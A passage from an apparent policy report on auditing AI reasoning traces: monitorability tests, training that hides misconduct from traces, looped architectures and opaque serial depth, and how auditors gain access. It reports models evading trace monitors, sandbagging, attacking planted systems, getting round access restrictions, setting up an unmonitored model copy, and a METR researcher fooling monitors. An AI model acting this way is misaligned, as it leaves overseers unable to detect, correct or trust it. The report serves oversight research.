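The adjustment is generous enough that a monitor can score high on these tests while missing many influenced runs. In the paper's version of this example, the hint influenced 94% of the hinted answers, so a monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced runs and still get a perfect score.

In the main comparison, the monitor saw either the trace alone, the model's actions and final answers alone, or all three. Overall, the trace alone was much more informative than the actions and answers, and having all three generally worked best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a partial exception: the monitor did relatively well with its actions, and its traces gave the lowest score. An auditor who can't see the trace would therefore usually lose a lot of information and would need the other kinds of evidence discussed later.

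Longer traces also tended to be easier to monitor. OpenAI found that a smaller model given longer to reason could nearly match a larger model's ability and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. Asking the model a follow-up question and showing the monitor the new trace also helped. An investigator could do the same after an incident if the developer had kept the conversation.

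The results have important limits. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made other OpenAI models look easier to monitor. Scores were very low on one test of whether models agree too readily with users, which is worrying for an assistant that takes suggestions from doctors. Some tasks meant to be impossible have an honest solution, so a monitor can lose points for a correct judgment. The models tested are now old, and OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

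### Would auditing spoil the evidence?

Auditing could make traces less reliable if the developer trained the model on the auditor's findings. Penalizing lines like "Give reflux as the reason" might teach the model to mislead a nurse without writing such lines.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues showed in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) that training can remove evidence of misconduct from a model's traces. Their models could earn reward on programming tasks by cheating on the tests, and their traces often revealed it. When the researchers penalised reasoning about cheating, the models learned to leave it out of their traces, but much of the cheating continued.

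Work in 2026 suggests that rewarding a trace makes it harder to monitor when that reward conflicts with the reward for the answer. If cheating earns a high score and mentioning it earns a penalty, a model cannot earn both rewards with an honest trace. A rule that the trace must be in capital letters causes no such conflict, because a model can describe its cheating in capitals. In experiments on hiding flaws in code and keeping track of coin flips, monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the other rewards.

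By this reasoning, penalties based on audit findings are especially risky. Auditors usually object to reasoning that led to a result the training had rewarded, so penalising the text while still rewarding the result creates this conflict.

Guan and colleagues also deliberately damaged traces to check whether their tests would detect it. In one training run, they rewarded a model for traces that made its later actions hard to predict. The tests detected a substantial drop in monitorability, which came mostly from the traces becoming much shorter. In another run, they penalised mentions of three specific topics. This reduced monitorability in only one of the 13 evaluations, so a less varied set of tests could easily have missed the damage.

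Ordinary training, which rewards only results, appears to be less harmful. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly steady, although it dipped noticeably in the middle of one run. This is a small sample, and Guan and colleagues do not rule out a decline at larger scales.

Training can also affect the trace indirectly. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parts of a model may produce both its trace and its answers, so training the answers to look good can change the trace too. Seeing the trace may also influence how people rate the answers, so an auditor who reads a model's traces should not rate its answers for training.

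If published audit methods end up in training data, they might make traces less revealing. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) report that training models on documents about monitoring has this effect. Developers could filter such documents out, but this would get harder if a law led to thousands of them.

### Keeping audits out of training

The safest rule is that nothing an auditor or monitor finds in a trace may affect a model's training reward. This is stricter than the evidence requires, since some rewards on traces seem harmless and some might make models safer. But it is easier to enforce than a rule that depends on predicting which rewards will conflict.

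OpenAI's stated policy is close to this. Besides leaving rewards unchanged after an alarm, the company aims not to grade traces during reinforcement learning. There is at least one exception. Guan and colleagues note that deliberative alignment, a safety training method, includes a single step that rewards the content of traces, and they say this could lead to obfuscation. An auditor should ask the developer to list any such exceptions.

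Developers have also broken the rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises Anthropic for lapses that affected Mythos, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The post adds that Anthropic did not rely much on traces when arguing that its models were safe, and that it probably takes more care with measures it does rely on. It also praises OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem.

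OpenAI then disclosed that it too had accidentally exposed traces to automated graders during some of the reinforcement learning for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, the company says it found no clear reduction in monitorability but cannot rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the analysis.

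An expert outside group had thus believed OpenAI was following the rule when it was not. Outsiders cannot reliably tell from a model's behaviour whether a developer is following the rule, so an auditor would need to check what text each grader received during training. That should be much easier than checking whether a trace is faithful, because the developer's code and training records should contain this information.

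Developers and hospitals can still act on a finding under the rule. The hospital can remove the 20% limit, and the developer can repair a faulty test or withdraw the model. The developer could also train the model to assign better priorities by scoring its choices against patients' later diagnoses, without using the trace. This would penalise the downgrade whatever reason the model wrote down.

Even then, some pressure would remain, because a developer who used audit results to choose between versions of a model might select the one that was best at producing clean traces. Korbak and colleagues raise a similar concern about repeatedly using monitors to find and fix flaws in training tasks. Choosing between a few versions probably creates much less pressure than adjusting the reward throughout training, but the pressure grows with each round. An auditor could reduce it by keeping some test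 cases secret and judging each version partly by what it did, including how it prioritised patients whose diagnoses were already known.

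## What happens when a model reasons without writing it down?

When a model can do more of its reasoning inside its layers, an auditor has less to read, and the text that remains is weaker evidence of how the model reached its decision. Both a model's design and its training affect how much it can reason this way. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra could solve much harder problems than its predecessor without writing a reasoning trace. Press reports described a new design that would help explain this, but OpenAI's chief scientist says the design has changed less than they suggested.

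### Why ordinary models need the text

An ordinary Transformer needs text for long reasoning because information only moves up through its fixed stack of layers. Each layer can do a lot of work in parallel, but if each step of a calculation needs the result of the one before, all the steps have to fit within the stack. Later tokens can use the internal results for earlier ones, but the number of layers still limits the length of the hidden chain of steps, however long the text is.

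This matters only for problems without a parallel shortcut. A model can add up 200 bed counts quickly by adding all the pairs at once, then adding those totals in pairs, and so on. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) argues that some kinds of planning probably have no such shortcut, though this rests on widely believed but unproven mathematical conjectures.

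A looped Transformer loosens the limit by running the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. The block's output goes straight back in as input, with no text in between. The design is attractive because it could save computing power. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. If these savings carried over to commercial models, the standard design would need two to ten times as much computing power for the same result. That would be a far higher monitorability tax than the 5% at which companies might keep a voluntary agreement.

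Other designs pass on internal states instead of words. In latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final internal state back in as the next input and writes nothing until it answers. A model could also save internal states as memory and read them in a later session, so one entry might contain the result of any amount of earlier hidden work. Groups of agents could exchange internal states too. If the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had done this, investigators would have had no readable messages between them to study.

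### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the limit on hidden reasoning *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a point people can interpret, such as a written token. To calculate it, they break the model's work into simple operations on at most two numbers and find the longest path between interpretable points. Adding four numbers counts as two steps, because the model can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

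Strictly, the depth is that of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Researchers usually can't find that circuit, so the published figures are upper limits. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these limits range from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard Transformer:

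depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token, and S is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. If d is 4,096 and S is 65,536, each layer adds 48 + 16 + 17, or 81 steps. The models in this table are invented, and the formula is only a rough guide for the last three.

| Invented model | Layers run between readable tokens | Opaque serial depth |
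|---|---|---|
| Standard, 60 layers | 60 | 4,860 |
| Standard, 120 layers | 120 | 9,720 |
| Looped, 60 layers, with the middle 20 run 4 times | 120 | 9,720 |
| Looped, 60 layers, with the middle 20 run 40 times | 840 | 68,040 |
| 60 layers, with 1,000 latent steps in place of words | 60,000 | 4,860,000 |

A looped model is therefore not necessarily deeper than a standard one with more layers. The worry is that adding loops increases depth much more easily than adding layers does. Text length matters much less, since doubling it would add only 60 steps to the first model.

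The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it repeatedly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated that the model is 28.6 times as deep as the matching standard model if nobody can interpret the intermediate step, but only 1.1 times as deep if somebody can. A law that capped depth would first have to define what counts as readable.

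Sheffield and colleagues propose a rule for settling whether a reasoning step counts as readable. It does if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, and if developers have not since added new kinds of output or turned the tokens into a code for something else. An assessor can apply the rule before training begins, using the design and the training plan. That would help with the objection that the method-neutral sabotage test gives results only after the developer has paid for the model.

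The drawback of this convenience is that the rule still counts a trace as readable even if ordinary training has garbled it. A low depth does not show whether an auditor could follow the text, and Sheffield and colleagues present the measure as a complement to direct tests. They also admit that long chains of trivial calculations give one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a misleadingly high score.

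### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the measures of how far a reasoning trace can be trusted, but better on most measures of behaviour.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of maths problem solved half the time without a trace | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that obeyed an instruction about their own form or content | 16.1% | 60.9% |
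| Deliberate wrong answers caught by a monitor reading only the trace, after the model was told to evade it | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Runs with a substantial attack on a planted, off-limits system | 55.4% | 0% |
| Runs in which the model tried to get round an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made the maths measurement in the top row. It warns that the Astra figure may be too high, because some of the problems could have been in the model's training data.

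On OpenAI's monitorability tests, monitors that read Astra's traces generally did worse than they had with Sol, even when they could also see its actions. Monitors that saw only the actions did better. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. The gap was smaller when the traces were long.

Length is only part of the explanation. In the test that adds a patient's opinion to a medical question, the opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in the trace seemed unrelated to it. Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. This runs against Young's finding that traces mention such influences far more often than answers do, so an auditor of a newer model should compare the trace with the answer rather than assume that the trace discloses more.

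In one example of a model controlling its trace, researchers asked Astra a trivia question and told it to think about something else in the trace. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. An auditor could easily read a trace like this but would learn nothing from it about how the model reached its answer.

OpenAI gave Astra secret maths problems to solve during a programming job, each of which it needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that saw both Astra's traces and its actions always detected the maths work. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to misconduct that takes little reasoning.

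Another test was less reassuring. Researchers told Astra to attack a planted system, and a monitor that read only the trace caught every successful attack. When the only change was to tell Astra that a monitor was reading its trace, the monitor caught substantially fewer, and some attacks had no trace. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught them all.

OpenAI says it is confident in releasing Astra despite the fall in monitorability because the model behaves better. The evidence for better behaviour is mixed. In the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the traces, so part of the drop from 73 flags to 34 could have come from traces that revealed less. The results on the planted system and the access restrictions are stronger evidence because they depend on what the model did.

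But Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. In the coding tasks, 9.6% of its traces showed such suspicion, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found this suspicion in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. It does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests as substantial evidence either way. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

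### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclosed

Davies and Bearman write that both companies have reported related problems with their 2026 models. Anthropic raised concerns mainly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its trace than Claude Mythos Preview when researchers used the most effective prompt. Anthropic's audits still find some unfaithful reasoning, although the trend is improving.

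Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but that its traces remained legible and informative. After adjusting for trace length, the company found that the model had no more control over its traces than Gemini 3.1 Pro did.

The companies used different tests, and each compared its model with another of its own, so these statements cannot show whose traces are most reliable. They suggest that the difficulty isn't limited to one design, since Davies and Bearman say nobody has confirmed a latent reasoning architecture in any leading model. But the same pattern could appear if Anthropic or Google had changed its design without announcing it, and outsiders would not know.

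### Did the design cause the decline?

The technology publication The Information first reported that Astra uses looping, and Kahn repeated this as fact in Fortune on the day of the release. OpenAI had not categorically confirmed it by the time of Davies and Bearman's review, which covers developments through October. Sebastian Raschka, who has written a technical explainer on looped models, also treats Astra's design as rumour. The closest thing to a confirmation is Kahn's report that OpenAI researchers told critics they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

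In a statement quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of OpenAI's present leading models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also expects trace monitoring to get harder for reasons that do not depend on architecture. The system card supports him on one point, as OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its trace, which grew especially during reinforcement learning. But this does not explain why Astra can solve so much more without a trace.

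Sheffield and colleagues, including Ryan Greenblatt, reply that GPT-4 may be the wrong comparison because it dates from 2023 and OpenAI's best models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower. If GPT-4's depth were 100, Astra's could be almost 200, which would be nearly three times that of a predecessor at 67. They think even a doubling would equal years of growth in standard designs. They say the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant part of it.

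Both sides could be partly right. AISI's maths figure rose almost ninefold, and it isn't clear that two or three times the depth could account for that. Training can teach a model to combine steps it would otherwise write out into one pass through its layers, which makes the trace less necessary without adding depth. OpenAI could help separate these explanations by publishing the depth of Sol and Astra, calculated by the same method.

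Other critics worried less about Astra than about what it might lead to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Pachocki's figure puts no limit on the next model or on a competitor's, so it doesn't resolve this concern. He seems to share it, since he said he was speaking up to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting.

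Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. He wrote this before Pachocki replied, and the charge looks overstated if the depth figure is accurate, but outsiders have only Pachocki's word for that figure.

### Redwood Research's proposal

A week after the release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) set out how companies could make such claims checkable. It would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that never leave the company. Redwood Research asks companies for three things:

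- They would regularly report the opaque serial depth of these models, with outside verification, and preferably whether their agents share internal states.
- They would publish their evidence on monitorability, perhaps every six months. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report to the public.
- They would publish a policy that says which designs they consider risky, what evidence would show such a design to be safe, and how they weigh performance against monitorability.

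The outside verifier might not see the design. Redwood Research thinks interviews with employees could be enough if staff also had a way to report false statements to the verifier. This seems plausible for large changes, because concealing a tenfold increase in depth would require many engineers to keep quiet. It is less convincing for a dispute like the one over Astra, which is about a factor of two or three, because interviewees could honestly differ by that much in how they count.

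Software could narrow the range. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have released a free program that calculates a model's depth from its code in seconds. Its results are about 28% higher than those of careful hand calculations. An outside evaluator could watch a developer run the program without taking a copy of the model's code. Redwood Research also suggests dividing each result by the depth of a public model, calculated in the same way, which would cancel out much of the error.

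The experiments in the second part would go further than most of those in OpenAI's system card. Testers would first ask a model to do something forbidden without being caught, then search for the most effective prompt, and finally train the model to hide what it was doing. Training matters because a model might deliberately do badly when testers only ask. OpenAI's evasion tests relied on instructions, so Astra may be capable of more than those tests showed.

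The proposal is voluntary. A legislature could require the depth report more easily than a minimum monitorability score, because the calculation is quick and does not depend on which test questions are chosen. But the report would measure only how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, and a shallow model could still learn to write misleading traces.

### What could a trace audit still catch?

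For a model like Astra, an audit that covered both traces and actions should still catch most misconduct that needs long planning. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, almost no successful sabotage got past a sensitive monitor that had access to the full record. In one of the exceptions, Astra set up an unmonitored copy of a model and described this as a permitted test, and the monitor let it pass.

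Deliberately poor work is much harder to catch. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on programming tasks and avoid detection, the first stage of OpenAI's monitoring system caught 2.1% of cases. On multiple-choice questions, the rate was close to zero for both Astra and Sol.

The triage case resembles these failures more than elaborate sabotage, because the decision takes little reasoning and a wrong "urgent" rating looks like an honest mistake. A model like Astra might write two lines of reasoning about reflux, or none.

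An auditor could find out how much the trace matters for this job by running the assistant on the same invented patients with its reasoning on and off. If it did equally well with its reasoning off, the auditor should treat a clean trace as very weak evidence that the decision was sound. A hospital could not run this test on Astra, because OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn the reasoning off completely. A law would have to assign the test to the developer or to an outside evaluator with deeper access.

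The law could also require developers to report how long the raw traces are in each covered use and how many are empty. These figures are easy to collect, and a sudden drop in length after an update would be a useful warning. Hospitals could not work them out from summaries, because a summary can be missing even when the model wrote a trace. AISI found that up to 80% of Astra's reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

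Legislators could go further and require a model to pass the on-and-off test before its developer can rely on its traces as evidence of safety. If a model handled emergency triage just as well without writing out its reasoning, its developer would need other evidence that it was safe for that use.

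## How could auditors read hidden traces without exposing secrets?

Developers can let an auditor read raw traces in confidence, and several have already done so. Most of their reasons for hiding traces from the public are much weaker when the reader is a vetted auditor who cannot take copies away. Independence is harder to achieve, because so far developers have mostly chosen the auditors and negotiated what they may publish. The access developers offer also excludes customers' data, so it would not cover the patient in the triage case.

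### Testing the reasons for secrecy

The main commercial reason for hiding traces is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the output of a better one. Traces are attractive for this because they contain the working as well as the answer. Davies and Bearman consider this concern legitimate. But distillation requires the text of the traces, and an auditor who can read them without downloading them would struggle to leak enough to train a model.

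According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, AI companies worry that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to rivals. The secrets a person can carry away are ideas, such as an unusual training method, so this is a better argument for restricting what auditors learn about a model's design than for restricting traces. Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Capable yet Parsimonious*, recovered what appears to be some of the hidden reasoning of leading commercial models through ordinary interfaces, so withholding traces protects developers less than it seems to.

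Traces can also contain dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. That is a strong reason not to publish them, but an auditor can still read them with precautions. METR (2026) lists some of its own, including asking staff to confirm new logins, escalating security alerts left unresolved after 12 hours, and testing its security at least once a year. The precautions should depend on the subject. A trace about reflux and jaw ache is very unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, so a hospital's auditor would not need the same security as one who studies biological risks.

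Privacy is a stronger objection than the first two to letting auditors read traces, at least when the traces come from real cases. Auditors can avoid the problem in general testing by using invented patients, but an investigator looking into one woman's downgrade needs the actual trace from her case. Privacy is a poor reason to withhold that trace from the woman herself, although someone might have to black out a relative's details first.

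The last reason is the Frontier Model Forum's worry that showing traces creates pressure to make them presentable. This applies to auditors too, because an auditor who could delay a release would give the developer a stronger reason to want clean traces than a critical news story would. Developers could reduce that pressure by keeping audit findings out of training. Hiding the traces from auditors would only stop them from checking the model's reasoning.

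### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What an auditor can establish | What an auditor cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | That the model reasoned, and roughly about what | What the summary left out, including the order of events |
| Raw traces through a restricted interface | How the model reasons about the auditor's own test cases | What it wrote in a past case, or how the developer trained it |
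| Secure room | What the surviving records of an incident contain | Whether the developer supplied all the records |
| Embedded evaluator | How the developer trains and monitors its models, and whether it keeps its commitments | What happened in customers' cases, under the terms Anthropic has announced |
| Queries run by the developer | How often a defined pattern appears in many real traces | Anything the query did not look for |

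A restricted interface could be an ordinary API that shows raw traces to one approved account, limits its usage and logs every request. An auditor could use it to repeat the tests with invented patients and read how the reasoning changed when the priority did. The developer would still control the model behind the interface, so the auditor would need evidence that the hospital was using the same version.

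An auditor working in a secure room reads records on the developer's machines and leaves with only approved notes. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident came close to this, since its team spent six days at OpenAI. The Illinois audit law will let developers insist on similar conditions. The auditor also needs software to help with long transcripts. METR's team presumably used models from OpenAI, the company it was investigating, because OpenAI supplied the API credits. An auditor should be able to bring in another company's model, or one that runs offline.

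An auditor can write a query, watch the developer run it and receive only totals, so nobody outside the company has to read a trace. Anthropic has done something similar with users' conversations, although not with reasoning traces. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without receiving raw transcripts or users' identities. The groups had about 60 days to analyse the results, 2,077 rows of aggregate data. The programme excluded API customers, so it would not have covered a hospital's assistant.

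Suppose that the auditor in the triage case asked how often a trace first reached "very urgent" and then settled on a lower priority. The (invented) results for one month might be:

| Traces | Number | Downgraded after reaching "very urgent" |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the 20% limit | 900 | 140 (about 16%) |
| Do not mention it | 4,100 | 30 (under 1%) |

This would justify a closer look without revealing anything about an individual patient. It would not prove that the limit caused the downgrades, because the limit probably comes up on busy evenings, when the department may also be short of beds. The software that sorted the traces could also have misread some of them. The auditor should therefore read a sample from both groups in a secure room, including some cases the query did not count as downgrades.

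All five forms leave open whether the records are genuine and complete, which may require cryptographic checks as well as access.

### What METR saw at four companies

The broadest precedent is METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers February to March 2026. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they use those models internally. METR says the model access included reasoning traces.

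METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says the depth of its access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

Some of the evidence would have been very hard to get from outside. METR used information about the models' architecture to conclude that none of the four companies' best models could carry out long chains of serial reasoning without writing a trace. The finding predates GPT-6 Astra, but an evaluator with the same access could check OpenAI's disputed statement about Astra's depth. The companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible were weaker evidence, because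 they do not rule out accidents like those at Anthropic and OpenAI.

One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic playing an AI agent trying to defeat the company's monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But METR says that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, the closest thing a person has to a trace. This is good evidence for monitoring traces, and METR could get it only by seeing how the real system worked.

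METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but METR says they had no editorial control over it. A company could therefore withhold the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion, but not the conclusion. These terms are better than METR's terms for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also let OpenAI block some conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR about any evidence the companies withheld.

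### Who can cut what

An evaluator can reduce the need for trust by commenting on the redactions. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redacted passages. Anthropic had labelled four of them as intellectual property, but METR noted that one of these was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. METR concluded that disclosing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. Such a check takes little time, and a law could require it wherever a developer redacts an audit report.

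OpenAI had more influence over the Hugging Face inquiry. It chose the period the inquiry covered and also changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian article based on Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main conclusions survived. This may be true, but such changes can still leave readers less worried than the first draft would have. An auditor could publish a list of the changes the developer asked for.

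Google DeepMind has so far described conditions for access more than a programme for providing it. Its safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, quoted by Davies and Bearman, says the company may grant access to "raw chain-of-thought traces to bound latent capabilities", meaning to estimate the most that a model could do. The access must be proportionate to a specific assurance objective, and Google presumably decides what is proportionate. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* also provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate". Access meant for estimating a model's capabilities is a poor fit for an inquiry into one hospital patient's case, which concerns what the model did.

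### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports. It added that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

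Anthropic announced more generous terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and internal access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

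Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic is developing two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits even to METR. The architecture rule may have exceptions. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying it would "generally seek" to share such information when it is "highly relevant" to a risk assessment. The customer data rule matters more to the hospital, because a triage trace contains the hospital's data. Even an evaluator working inside the developer would probably be unable to read it. The hospital could give permission, but the developer would also have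 to agree and set up a way to share the trace.

Reuters also reports that companies have discussed having their own employees observe embedded evaluators at work. This might protect secrets, but staff would be less likely to admit a problem with a colleague listening. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews. Another measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR could use separate teams if the rule applied to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations could prevent studies like the Frontier Risk Report, which drew on access to four companies.

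By mid-October, OpenAI had not presented a plan for embedding evaluators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. РБК-Україна reports that more than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent assessments, broad access to models and protection for auditors from company retaliation.

### Who chose the evaluator, and who paid?

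| Arrangement | Who chose the evaluator | Who paid | Developer's power over the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | Companies agreed to take part in METR's project | METR took no fee; companies gave access | Approved the disclosure of non-public evidence |
| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | METR took no fee; OpenAI gave API credits | Could redact any non-public information |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic provides offices and hardware | Narrow redactions that METR can dispute |
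| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Not settled when announced |

Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard fairly well. METR's *Featured Research* says the organisation does not accept payment for risk assessments, although companies have given it access and tokens. Tom's Hardware reports that METR's money comes from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

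Accenture, a consulting firm, has a much closer relationship with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will fund the work directly because pooled and government funding, which Anthropic says would be better, do not exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A critical report could therefore damage Accenture's relationship with Anthropic both as a paid evaluator and as a major customer.

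An unpaid evaluator can still depend on a developer, because the developer decides whether to invite it back, as METR's Hugging Face team was well aware. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the best evidence that METR can resist this pressure. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR published its view that the company had not adequately supported the report's conclusion. The criticism evidently did not end the relationship, since Anthropic gave METR deeper access later that year. But one developer's tolerance is a weak safeguard, because another developer might choose an evaluator with a record of milder criticism.

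Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to banking supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison is useful for describing access, but it makes the scheme look more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank cannot choose them, negotiate what they may report or dismiss them. The scheme would be closer to the banking model if developers were charged a fee and a public body appointed the evaluators.

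### When a court reads the secret

A patient or borrower, unlike a safety evaluator, wants an explanation of one decision. The EU Court of Justice ruled on a conflict between such a request and trade secrecy on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she could not be relied on to pay. She asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining it more fully, partly on grounds of trade secrecy.

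The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court held that the company had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

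The Court ruled that a company cannot refuse disclosure simply by invoking a trade secret, and that national law cannot make refusal the general rule. But the person does not automatically get to see the secret. If the company believes the information is protected, it must give that information to the data protection authority or court, which must weigh the competing interests case by case and decide how much the person may see.

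In the triage case, a judge could read the raw trace in private, perhaps with a technical expert and a doctor, and give the patient the part about the 20% limit. The developer would not have to publish a trace that rivals could copy. The patient would learn whether the text supported the hospital's explanation, which she could not learn from the answer alone.

She would face several obstacles first. The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, but a nurse approved her priority. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court treated a credit score as itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The patient could argue that the nurse relied on the assistant in the same way, but a court might find that the nurse exercised independent judgment.

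The patient might also get an explanation without anyone opening the trace. The hospital could rerun her case with a man's details, or without the limit, and report what changed. The Court accepted explanations of this kind, so a judge might consider this one sufficient. The trace would matter more if the results were ambiguous or the hospital's explanation conflicted with its other records.

The hospital is probably the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the patient's data, so it has the duty to explain. But it cannot give a judge a trace it cannot decrypt. If the developer processes data on the hospital's behalf, the GDPR requires their contract to oblige the developer to help with requests like the patient's. The ruling does not settle whether that help includes decrypting a trace, so a hospital would be wise to include decryption in the contract from the start.

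The ruling strengthens the hospital's position in negotiations, because trade secrecy alone no longer justifies the developer's refusal when a court could read the material in private. But it gives the hospital no right to read traces for its own purposes, such as checking the assistant's quality or defending itself in a lawsuit. Legislators could go further than the ruling and let the court or authority demand the trace directly from whichever company holds it.

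## How could an auditor check that a trace is genuine and complete?

An auditor can easily check that nobody has edited a trace since a given date and, with more effort, can test whether the stated model wrote it. Missing runs are harder to find, because the auditor needs a list of runs compiled by someone other than the developer. None of these checks shows that a trace reflects how the model reached its answer.

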